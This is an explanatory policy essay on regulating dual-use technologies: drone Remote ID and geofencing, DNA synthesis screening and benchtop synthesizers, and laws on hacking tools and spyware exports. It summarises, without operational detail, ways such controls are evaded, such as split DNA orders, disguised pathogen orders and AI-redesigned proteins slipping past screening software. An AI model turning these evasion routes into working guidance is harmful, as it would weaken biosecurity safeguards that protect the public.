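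Welsh's argument is reasonable in principle, since governments should probably decide where people may fly, and a private company's map can be wrong or out of date. But DJI removed a control that could prevent a flight and relied on identifying the operator afterwards, while local police still couldn't look up a drone's owner.

Geofencing did little to stop determined people, because software for disabling DJI's limits was available online, but it probably restrained everyone else. When ASSURE plotted the heights of flights, those above the legal ceiling stopped at about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in a DJI app. People who ignored the law, or didn't know it, still stayed within the software's limit.

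ASSURE's researchers predicted that more drones would enter restricted areas after the change. DroneXL treats the 58 percent figure as a sign that the change did damage, but one year's figure can't show that without a comparable earlier one.

### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

Drones contain radio transmitters, so a new model needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can sell it in the United States. On 22 December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made models. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved. DJI sued, and the case was still in the courts in March 2026.

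The FCC restricted foreign-made drones because it was concerned that a foreign manufacturer could collect images and location data or gain remote access to the drones. The restriction has little to do with misuse by operators, who could do the same things with an American-made drone. It is still a new control on producers of a technology that had been cheap for a decade. Remote ID also put duties on manufacturers after drones had spread, because the FAA wanted to identify the growing number of operators. The American government has therefore regulated drone producers more as drones became common, although the first general duty, registration, fell on owners.

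DroneXL, which earns commission on some drone sales, opposes the restriction. It argues that the FCC acted without the security audit Congress had asked for, and that American companies can't replace DJI soon. Skydio, the best-known American maker, accounted for about 1 percent of detected drones. An Oregon government survey of 25 state transport departments found 467 drones that the agencies had grounded or could use only in limited ways. Wisconsin's department had lost its entire fleet.

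The policy could also make misuse harder to control later. While DJI makes nearly all consumer drones, a single software update from the company can change what most of them will do. If several smaller manufacturers replace DJI, regulators will have to enforce Remote ID against each of them, and SkySafe's results suggest that smaller brands are worse at complying.

### Drones that don't broadcast

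People who plan to drop drugs into a prison or attack a crowd can build a drone without Remote ID, buy an old one or disable the transmitter. They can also use software published by hobbyists to make a cheap circuit board broadcast the positions of drones that don't exist. Registration and Remote ID therefore mainly help police find careless people and those who break minor rules openly. This is still useful, because a careless operator can bring down a helicopter.

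The usual reply is that a drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID is suspicious for that reason. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could be "operating with a criminal purpose". But police must still detect the drone that isn't broadcasting, using radar, cameras, receivers that pick up its control signal, or some other method. Those systems cost far more than a phone, which can receive Remote ID, and some military drones are now controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so they send no radio control signal.

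How useful silence is as a warning sign also depends on how many harmless operators broadcast. Suppose that 1,000 harmless drones and one hostile drone that doesn't broadcast fly near a stadium in a season. If 99 percent of the harmless drones broadcast, police will see 11 silent drones, including the hostile one. If only 60 percent broadcast, police will see 401 and will soon stop treating silence as suspicious. The registration figures suggest that the United States is closer to the second case, and some silent flights are legal because light recreational drones are exempt. Better compliance by hobbyists would make attackers easier to find, even if no attacker complied.

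Police need legal authority to stop a hostile drone once they have found it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio link is generally illegal too. In 2024 only some federal agencies could use counter-drone technology, and only in certain situations (GAO). In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence law. The Act lets state and local police and prison authorities disable or seize threatening drones after federal training.

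More officers with this power will have to identify drones quickly in difficult cases. In July 2024 the FAA closed the airspace over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit and warned that federal agencies might seize or destroy drones that broke the restriction. ASSURE's sensors detected two drones inside the zone. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, because it had a clear view of the protected site. They couldn't explain the other, which was two blocks away and had a poor view. Both were broadcasting, so an officer with access to the register could have checked who owned them before anyone tried to bring them down.

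## Who checks a DNA order when the machine is in the buyer's own lab?

A company that sells synthetic DNA can check the customer before it makes anything, whereas Remote ID can help police only once a drone is in the air. Many large DNA suppliers have chosen to check customers since the late 2000s. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so it could take the supplier out of the process. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy requiring these machines to block any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised.

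This is a design mandate, like the New York and California laws on 3D printers. It has a better chance of working because only a few companies make capable machines, and each machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people and institutions that take federal research money.

### How a laboratory buys DNA

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four chemical units called nucleotides, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher who needs a gene can paste its sequence into a supplier's website, and the company builds the molecule and mails it to her. She doesn't need a sample of the organism the gene came from. In 2024 one supplier quoted $7,500 and 40 working days for a 12,000-letter sequence, according to *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

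Suppliers were a natural place to check DNA orders because a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone, and few laboratories could make long DNA molecules themselves. In 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended focusing on this step (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that there are now more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide, and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. The count overstates the gap, since big companies that do screen make much of the world's synthetic DNA, but a person with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

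### What the supplier checks

Suppliers look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. They also carry out customer verification, meaning that they check who the buyer is and whether the purchase is legitimate. A typical order goes through these steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, a specialist looks at what the sequence is and how closely it resembles the dangerous one.
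3. The company checks the customer's identity, institution and intended use.
4. It then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

The second step, expert review of the matches, is expensive. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so most matches are false alarms, and short sequences produce more of them than long ones. In the late 2000s the price of DNA was falling so fast that sales barely covered the cost of expert review, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed comparing orders automatically, with no human review, against a preselected list of dangerous sequences that they would keep updating. Critics said this would catch less than many firms' existing methods, and the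 two companies withdrew the plan within months.

A supplier that skips these checks saves money and delivers faster. Gammack, whose company sells DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such suppliers may win the order.

Even suppliers that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments. The researchers knew how screening works and set out to defeat it, so the test doesn't measure how often suppliers would stop a less skilled buyer.

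### From a voluntary protocol to a funding condition

Public concern began in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Two years later Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the smallpox virus covered any virus with at least 85 percent of its gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that by filling an ordinary order they might help commit a serious felony.

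In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The full genome has about 185,000 letters, and he had consulted scientists to make the fragment as harmless as possible. The story embarrassed the industry, and that summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on common practices. Epstein and colleagues write that the founders also hoped to influence regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

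Its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), has lasted. Five companies founded it in November 2009, and its members follow a shared protocol for screening orders and customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Officials preferred guidance to a law because they could update guidance as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator.

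| Year | Measure | Force | Shortest sequence to screen | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Voluntary | 200 letters | Not covered |
| 2023 | Revised guidance | Voluntary | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Makers should screen jobs and verify buyers |
| 2024 | White House framework | Condition of federal research funding | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Makers had to verify buyers, and screen jobs from October 2026 |
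| 2026 | National policy (NSTM-6) | Condition of funding, with testing and penalties | 50 letters | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |

The 2023 revision recommended that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern, not only the supplier, verify the recipient and keep a record, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. It also asked manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers to identify such sequences before the machine makes them.

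The 2024 framework was the first of these federal measures with any force. It made life-science funding conditional on researchers buying synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gives the official summary). The advisory board had recommended such a condition 18 years earlier. But suppliers certified their own compliance, and nobody tested whether their screening worked.

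*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the framework's first stage. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement and a plan to cover research done without federal money. They took 18 months, and the date for the second stage passed before they finished.

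### What benchtop machines can make

Laboratories have been able to buy benchtop synthesizers since the 1980s. The early ones made pieces of fewer than 50 letters, which researchers used for tests and for copying DNA. IFP described the market in December 2024, and newer machines may have appeared since:

- DNA Script, a French company, sold a machine for $292,000 that makes up to 96 pieces at a time, each up to 120 letters long.
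- Telesis sold one for $418,700 that joins short pieces together but does not make them.
- Evonetix and Switchback Systems said that they were developing machines for whole genes, without giving a price or a date.
- At least five other companies made simpler machines for pieces shorter than 80 letters.

IFP considered these machines of little use for making a whole viral genome, because joining so many short pieces is difficult. But the older screening rules already didn't cover them. A supplier that checked only sequences of 200 letters or more would not have checked anything DNA Script's machine could make.

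Forecasters whom IFP consulted expected a machine that could make DNA 5,000 letters long by about September 2028, and thought the cheapest would cost about $190,000 in 2030. Their median estimate was that manufacturers would sell 54 such machines worldwide by then, though the middle half of the forecasts ran from 11 to 172. Demand is uncertain because mail-order DNA is already cheap and central suppliers can adopt the same new methods. If sales are anywhere near that low, inspectors could keep track of every machine, which they could not do for the millions of 3D printers already in use.

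### Where a check can still go

When buyers synthesize DNA in their own labs, at least three points of control remain: the sale of the machine, the software that runs it and the chemicals it uses.

A manufacturer can verify a buyer when it sells the machine, but that check happens once, and a university may let dozens of people use the machine or resell it years later. Export rules have the same problem. The United States requires licences to export synthesizers designed to make DNA strands longer than 1,500 letters, and the Australia Group also lists them. In 2021 Telesis found that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries, potentially in breach of American law.

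The machine's software can send each sequence to a screening service and start the job only after the service approves it. Many laboratories dislike this because the sequence could reveal a valuable unreleased drug or vaccine design, and some keep their equipment offline. They would prefer a machine that screens jobs by itself. IFP replies that an isolated machine can't receive updates when scientists identify new threats, can't alert anyone to repeated attempts to make something dangerous, and can't detect a dangerous sequence that someone has split between two machines.

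As a compromise, a laboratory can submit a sequence to an outside service, receive a digital permit for that sequence alone, and carry the permit to an offline machine on a hardware key. SecureDNA, a screening organisation based in Switzerland, has already put this system on benchtop machines. The service receives the request, but cryptography can hide much of its content, so the state can monitor synthesis without collecting everyone's research.

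Sales of the machine's reagents offer a third opportunity for checks. DNA Script's machine uses the company's own reagents, so the company keeps dealing with the customer for as long as the machine is in use. The 2023 guidance recommends verifying people who buy such reagents, and IFP proposes recording each transfer, as American law requires for prescription medicines. These measures would be much less effective if other firms sold compatible reagents, which is a common problem with controls on ingredients.

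### The policy of November 2026

The White House published the *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, or NSTM-6, on 5 November. The fullest public account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for a wider law. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop machines from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". It works like this:

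- Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. It may work offline only in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified.
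- NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests both software and suppliers with simulated attacks.
- Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

Direct reporting and outside testing are the largest improvements on the 2024 framework. A buyer refused by one company can try another, so a refusal does much more good if investigators hear about it. NIST's tests replace the suppliers' own assurances, which the MIT experiment had shown offered little protection against a capable opponent.

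A recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027.

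The policy formally places the duty on the buyer, since a company that wants no federally funded customers can ignore it. In practice it regulates producers, because the buyer only has to choose from a list, while the companies do the screening and the manufacturers have to redesign their machines. Before 2024 no general federal rule required a DNA supplier to screen anything, so regulation here has moved towards producers as the technology has spread.

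### Buyers and machines outside the policy

*A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Companies, private laboratories and individuals in that group may buy from anyone. NSTM-6 encourages suppliers to screen every order, but NTI found nothing in it that would make them do so. Large suppliers with both federally funded and private customers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems would be awkward. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and is the obvious next choice for a buyer rejected elsewhere.

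Several biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified approval in a *Science* report, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarised for Chinese readers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder, but pointed out that somebody could still split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies.

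Lowering the threshold is a hard way to meet Esvelt's objection, because screening shorter sequences causes more false alarms. Comparing orders across suppliers is a better remedy. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to look for short sequences that a customer could join into a longer one, but each company sees only its own orders. Screeners that serve many suppliers could notice more, if their customers trust them with confidential designs.

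Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them as trade-ins, but doesn't require them to do either. This gap is small for now because the machines in use make short pieces of DNA. It would have been much larger if the government had waited until laboratories owned hundreds of machines that could make whole genes.

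Money may be the most immediate problem. NIST has to write standards, verify software and test suppliers in under a year, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money was assured. If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have few verified screeners to use. Esvelt also expected a heavy extra workload for university biosafety officers.

Certifying suppliers can also make it harder to hide the careless ones from bad actors. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants to keep bad actors from telling which suppliers are careless. But federally funded buyers need to know who is certified,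 and a list published for them would also show who isn't.

### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software flags sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. People can use AI design tools to rewrite much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so the new version may no longer resemble the original.

In October 2025 *Science* published a test of this weakness by a Microsoft-led team. The researchers used openly available design software to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. Detection varied widely, and some tools missed a large share of the variants. The researchers warned the developers privately, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The updated tools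 caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to work.

The researchers ran the whole test on computers and did not make the proteins, so they could not tell whether any variant that escaped detection would have been dangerous. The 97 percent figure covers variants of known proteins designed with one generation of tools. It is weak evidence about proteins with no known relative, and it is not the share of attacks that screening would stop. Someone will have to repeat the test as design tools improve, which is a good reason to give NIST the job permanently and fund it.

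### The bills in Congress

A statute could cover private buyers and would be harder for a later president to withdraw. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Gammack, it would require suppliers to screen orders and customers and direct federal agencies to set up a national framework. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

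The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, apparently this one, as narrower than the Senate's. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI therefore proposes a combined bill for the next Congress. That bill would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers, and would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules.

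Support for legislation is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Nobel laureate David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). AI executives give up little by signing, because DNA companies would do the work. The DNA companies' endorsement is therefore more telling, but they could also benefit. A universal rule would remove the price advantage of competitors that skip screening, and large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench incumbents.

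States have begun to act as well. A 2022 California law covers DNA purchases by the state's public universities, but it doesn't explicitly mention benchtop manufacturers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. A California bill, AB 1864, proposed screening requirements for suppliers in the state. Gammack welcomes the effort but argues that if rules differ from state to state, customers could easily avoid them by ordering elsewhere.

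### Europe, Britain and China

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a stricter system than the American one. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain's guidance, issued in October 2024, resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary.

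ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers but no national screening policy. Some of its largest companies, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders. ChinaTalk argues that the United States should raise screening in its AI talks with China because it is a narrow request that neither government has a strong reason to refuse.

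American rules may have some effect abroad without an agreement. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They reason that a rule covering everyone who sells to those buyers could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because a foreign company that starts screening orders from American customers may screen its other orders too. This seems plausible for a large exporter, but a small supplier with only local customers would have no such reason to start screening.

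### Is synthesis the right place to check?

AI has strengthened the case for treating DNA synthesis as a chokepoint. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure and a design tool can propose a sequence, but neither can make the DNA. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Designs like these can't do anything until someone makes the DNA, so a check at that step works whichever AI system the person used, including one with open weights that no company supervises.

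How much AI has lowered the other barriers is less certain. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but answering questions is easier than doing the work. SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that the language models often gave wrong advice (Homeland Security Newswire). Newer models may do better.

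Gronvall objects that synthesis is only one way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, and pathogens also exist in nature and in laboratory collections. Epstein and colleagues note, however, that some specialists regard ordering short pieces of DNA as only the first step in a complicated process.

Her objection is strong for pathogens that a skilled person could get elsewhere. It is much weaker for smallpox, whose last known stocks are in two high-security laboratories, and for an AI-designed sequence that exists nowhere in nature. Screening is most useful in those two cases, which are also among those that most worry specialists. Other American rules cover part of the remaining risk by requiring laboratories to have government authorisation to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

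Gronvall considers screening necessary but thinks it gets too much emphasis relative to other defenses. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in any future pandemic, whether natural or caused by people.

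## Should the law restrict hacking tools or only their misuse?

A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. A similar list would not work for hacking tools, because people who defend computer networks use many of the same programs as people who attack them. Making a hacking tool also requires no factory or special machine.

Laws against hacking tools depend heavily on what a person meant to do with the tool. Prosecutors have used them successfully against people who sold attack software to criminals, but the laws left honest researchers unsure whether their work was legal. International export controls added to that uncertainty from 2013 until the participating countries narrowed them. Governments and companies have since put more pressure on particular sellers.

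### The same program, with and without permission

A company that wants to know whether criminals could get into its network can pay someone to try, which is called penetration testing. A typical test goes like this:

1. The tester runs a scanner, such as the free program Nmap, to list the services that the company's computers offer to the outside world.
2. She looks for flaws in those services.
3. She runs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a computer obey her commands.
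4. She installs a program that lets her control that computer remotely, and tries to reach others from it.
5. She reports what she found so that the company can fix it.

An intruder can take the first four steps with the same software, then steal the company's data or demand a ransom. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the program.

### Three tool offences

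The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first international treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise dealing in hacking tools. According to the convention's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters feared a black market in such tools and wanted the law to act "at the source", before anyone broke into a computer.

The drafters debated at length which tools the offence should cover. They rejected limiting it to tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors would rarely be able to prove the offence. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would then depend on intent alone. They settled on tools designed or adapted "primarily" to commit an offence, a limit they expected would usually exclude dual-use programs.

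Britain chose something close to the option the drafters had rejected. In 2006 Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The section covers any "article", including any program or data (*Computer misuse offences*, on the government's legislation site). In 2015 Parliament extended it to people who obtain a tool for their own use (Better Regulation, *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse*, 2015).

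Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in August 2007. It covers programs "whose purpose" is to spy on or intercept data, and other sections extend it to damaging data and sabotaging computers.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c, as the court read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which programs | Those designed or adapted primarily for an offence | Any | Those whose author meant them for an offence, if that intention is outwardly visible |
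| State of mind | Direct intent that someone use the tool for an offence | Intent or, for a supplier, belief that such use is likely | Preparing an offence, but accepting that one may follow is enough |
| Possession | Covered | Not covered alone, but obtaining is | Not covered alone, but obtaining is |
| Authorised testing | Explicitly excluded | No explicit exception | Lawful with the owner's consent |
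| Maximum prison term | Left to each state | Two years | One year in 2007, now two |

The Convention also lets states opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still ban the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and access codes.

The German wording worried the security industry because "purpose" is ambiguous. In *Stellungnahme*, an expert statement to the Bundestag, Stuckenberg had warned that the law must not cover a program just because it could be used for crime, since people can misuse even harmless everyday programs. The government replied that the law excluded dual-use tools, but it had also said that the law could cover a program if crime was only one of its purposes.

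Three people complained to Germany's Constitutional Court. One managed a penetration-testing firm that got some of its software from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students Nmap and similar tools and knew that a few had used them to break into other people's computers.

The court refused to hear the complaints in May 2009, but its reasoning protected the complainants. According to a law journal's summary of the ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a program does not fall under section 202c merely because it is suitable for committing crimes, so dual-use tools are outside the offence. A tester may even obtain real malware from a dubious forum for a test the computer's owner has approved.

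The professor would have less legal protection in Britain. Nmap is outside both the German offence and Article 6, because nobody designed it mainly for crime. Section 3A has no such limit, so a professor who supplied Nmap believing that a student was "likely" to misuse it could be committing an offence. A British prosecutor would probably not charge him, but he would be relying on that prosecutor's judgement.

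### Prosecutions and chilled research

The clearest convictions under section 3A involved people who sold to criminals. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, wrote Titanium Stresser, a service that customers used to flood websites with traffic in more than 1.7 million attacks. A court jailed him in 2017. Goncalo Esteves sold software that disguised malware from antivirus programs and ran a website where customers could check whether the disguise worked. He received a two-year prison sentence in 2018.

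American prosecutors have used the general law on aiding a crime against sellers of hacking tools. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and advertised it on a forum popular with hackers. He at first maintained that it was for legitimate administrators, but he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2018 to 33 months in prison. His case suggests that a seller's advertising and choice of customers can prove intent even when the program has lawful uses.

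Honest testers have rarely, if ever, been convicted under these tool offences. Soon after Germany passed its law, prosecutors in Bonn declined to pursue the federal information security agency, which a magazine had reported for linking to a password cracker. Another magazine's editor then reported himself for distributing security tools on a disc, and prosecutors dropped that case too.

Some researchers had already changed their behaviour by then. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in Germany, and the security researcher Stefan Esser removed exploits from his website. In 2013 a draft text for an inquiry commission of the German parliament still described uncertainty in security firms and universities, and proposed a review of the hacking laws (Bundestag (2013)). These examples show that the law discouraged some research, but not how much.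 Nobody seems to have compared the output of German researchers with that of researchers elsewhere.

Laws against unauthorised access endanger researchers more than the tool offences do. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he found in a company's software to enter its database. He had then reported that the database exposed customers' details. In Britain, police visited Simon Whittaker, a security consultant, after wrongly connecting his research to the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 (Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

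Nearly two-thirds of British security professionals say the Computer Misuse Act hinders their work, according to *CyberUp reacts to new amendment tabled to Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The figure may overstate the problem because it comes from the CyberUp Campaign's own research, and the group wants the Act changed.

### Protecting researchers by statute

The Earl of Erroll, a member of the House of Lords, recalled in January 2025 that he and his colleagues had been unhappy with the British law but accepted it because hacking tools were freely available. He complained that it offered "no defence against being a good guy" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Peers proposed a defence for researchers that month but withdrew it.

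Ministers then moved slowly towards a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. Opposition MPs proposed a formal review of whether it was needed (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, 2026), but the sponsors withdrew that proposal and a similar one in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances.

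In the King's Speech in May 2026, the government promised to reform the Act through a National Security Bill. It said the bill would help security professionals, but also create Cyber Crime Risk Orders to control offenders' behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the reform mentions only new police powers. In July the bill was still "forthcoming", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, so researchers still had no published defence they could rely on.

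The main objection is that criminals would use the defence too. In March 2026, a peer warned against "a perverse incentive" that would let people who intended harm escape punishment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

Portugal tried to prevent this by attaching conditions to a law it passed in 2025. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or flood a system with traffic, and within 10 days of a vulnerability being fixed they must delete any data they obtained (Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026)). Someone who steals data to sell would not meet these conditions, whatever he said about his motives.

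The British debate is mainly about section 1 of the Act, which covers unauthorised access. But section 3A punishes supplying tools for "an offence under section 1", so if Parliament made good-faith access lawful, it would probably also protect people who supply tools for it, depending on the drafting.

The United Nations cybercrime convention may lead more countries to adopt offences covering hacking tools. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Its offence on the misuse of devices closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, including the word "primarily" and the exception for authorised testing. The UN convention also defines electronic data to include programs, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) sets out.

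Security researchers objected that the convention does not require states to protect people who look for flaws in good faith but without permission. The convention will enter into force only after 40 states ratify it, and some states were still changing their laws in 2026. Malaysia's parliament passed a bill that summer to replace its 1997 computer crime law and meet both treaties' requirements (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026, *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*).

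### The intrusion-software controls

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers found that European companies had sold surveillance software to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export control lists, added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to run outside commands.

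The list controlled the systems that create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The aim was to restrict companies that sold complete spying systems without restricting every exploit. But a researcher who explains to a manufacturer how an exploit works may be sharing technology the list controlled.

The European Union applied the controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version that would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department would also refuse licences by default for products that could use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

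Companies and researchers sent more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues in many countries by email, in bug reports and in person. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where it had planned to buy newly discovered flaws, because taking them out of Japan was legally complex.

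The Commerce Department abandoned the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to change the list. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.

The United States finally issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It included the 2017 exemptions and a new licence exception for other cybersecurity exports. That exception lets companies send most tools to most countries without a licence, but it excludes embargoed countries and restricts sales to customers in countries such as China and Russia, especially government customers. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

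Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. She writes an exploit and emails the company an explanation of how she built it, so that its engineers can reproduce the problem. She could also sell the explanation to a German broker who resells exploits.

| Version | Email to the manufacturer | Sale to the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list, 2013 | Controlled | Controlled |
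| US draft, 2015 (never in force) | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Wassenaar list, 2017 | Exempt | Controlled |
| US rule, 2021 | Exempt | No licence needed, unless she has reason to expect unauthorised use |

Under the 2015 draft, she could have described the flaw to the manufacturer without a licence, but she would have needed one to explain privately how to develop the exploit. She would not have needed a licence to post the whole explanation online, where criminals could also read it, because American export law exempts published information.

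The 2017 exemptions fixed this by basing the rule on why someone sends the information and who receives it. They did less about the sales that had prompted the controls, since a government can choose to license a spyware export. Italy gave the surveillance company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and did not revoke it until 2016.

### Spyware sellers and their customers

Commercial spyware can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone, in some cases without the owner touching anything. Its main customers are governments, and the police or intelligence agency using it often also decides whether that use is lawful, so laws against misuse do little. Other governments have therefore pressured the companies that sell it.

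In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on a list of companies that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused. In March 2024 the Treasury froze the American assets of the spyware group Intellexa and its founder.

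The United States has not applied this pressure consistently. In 2025 the immigration agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, and that December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa.

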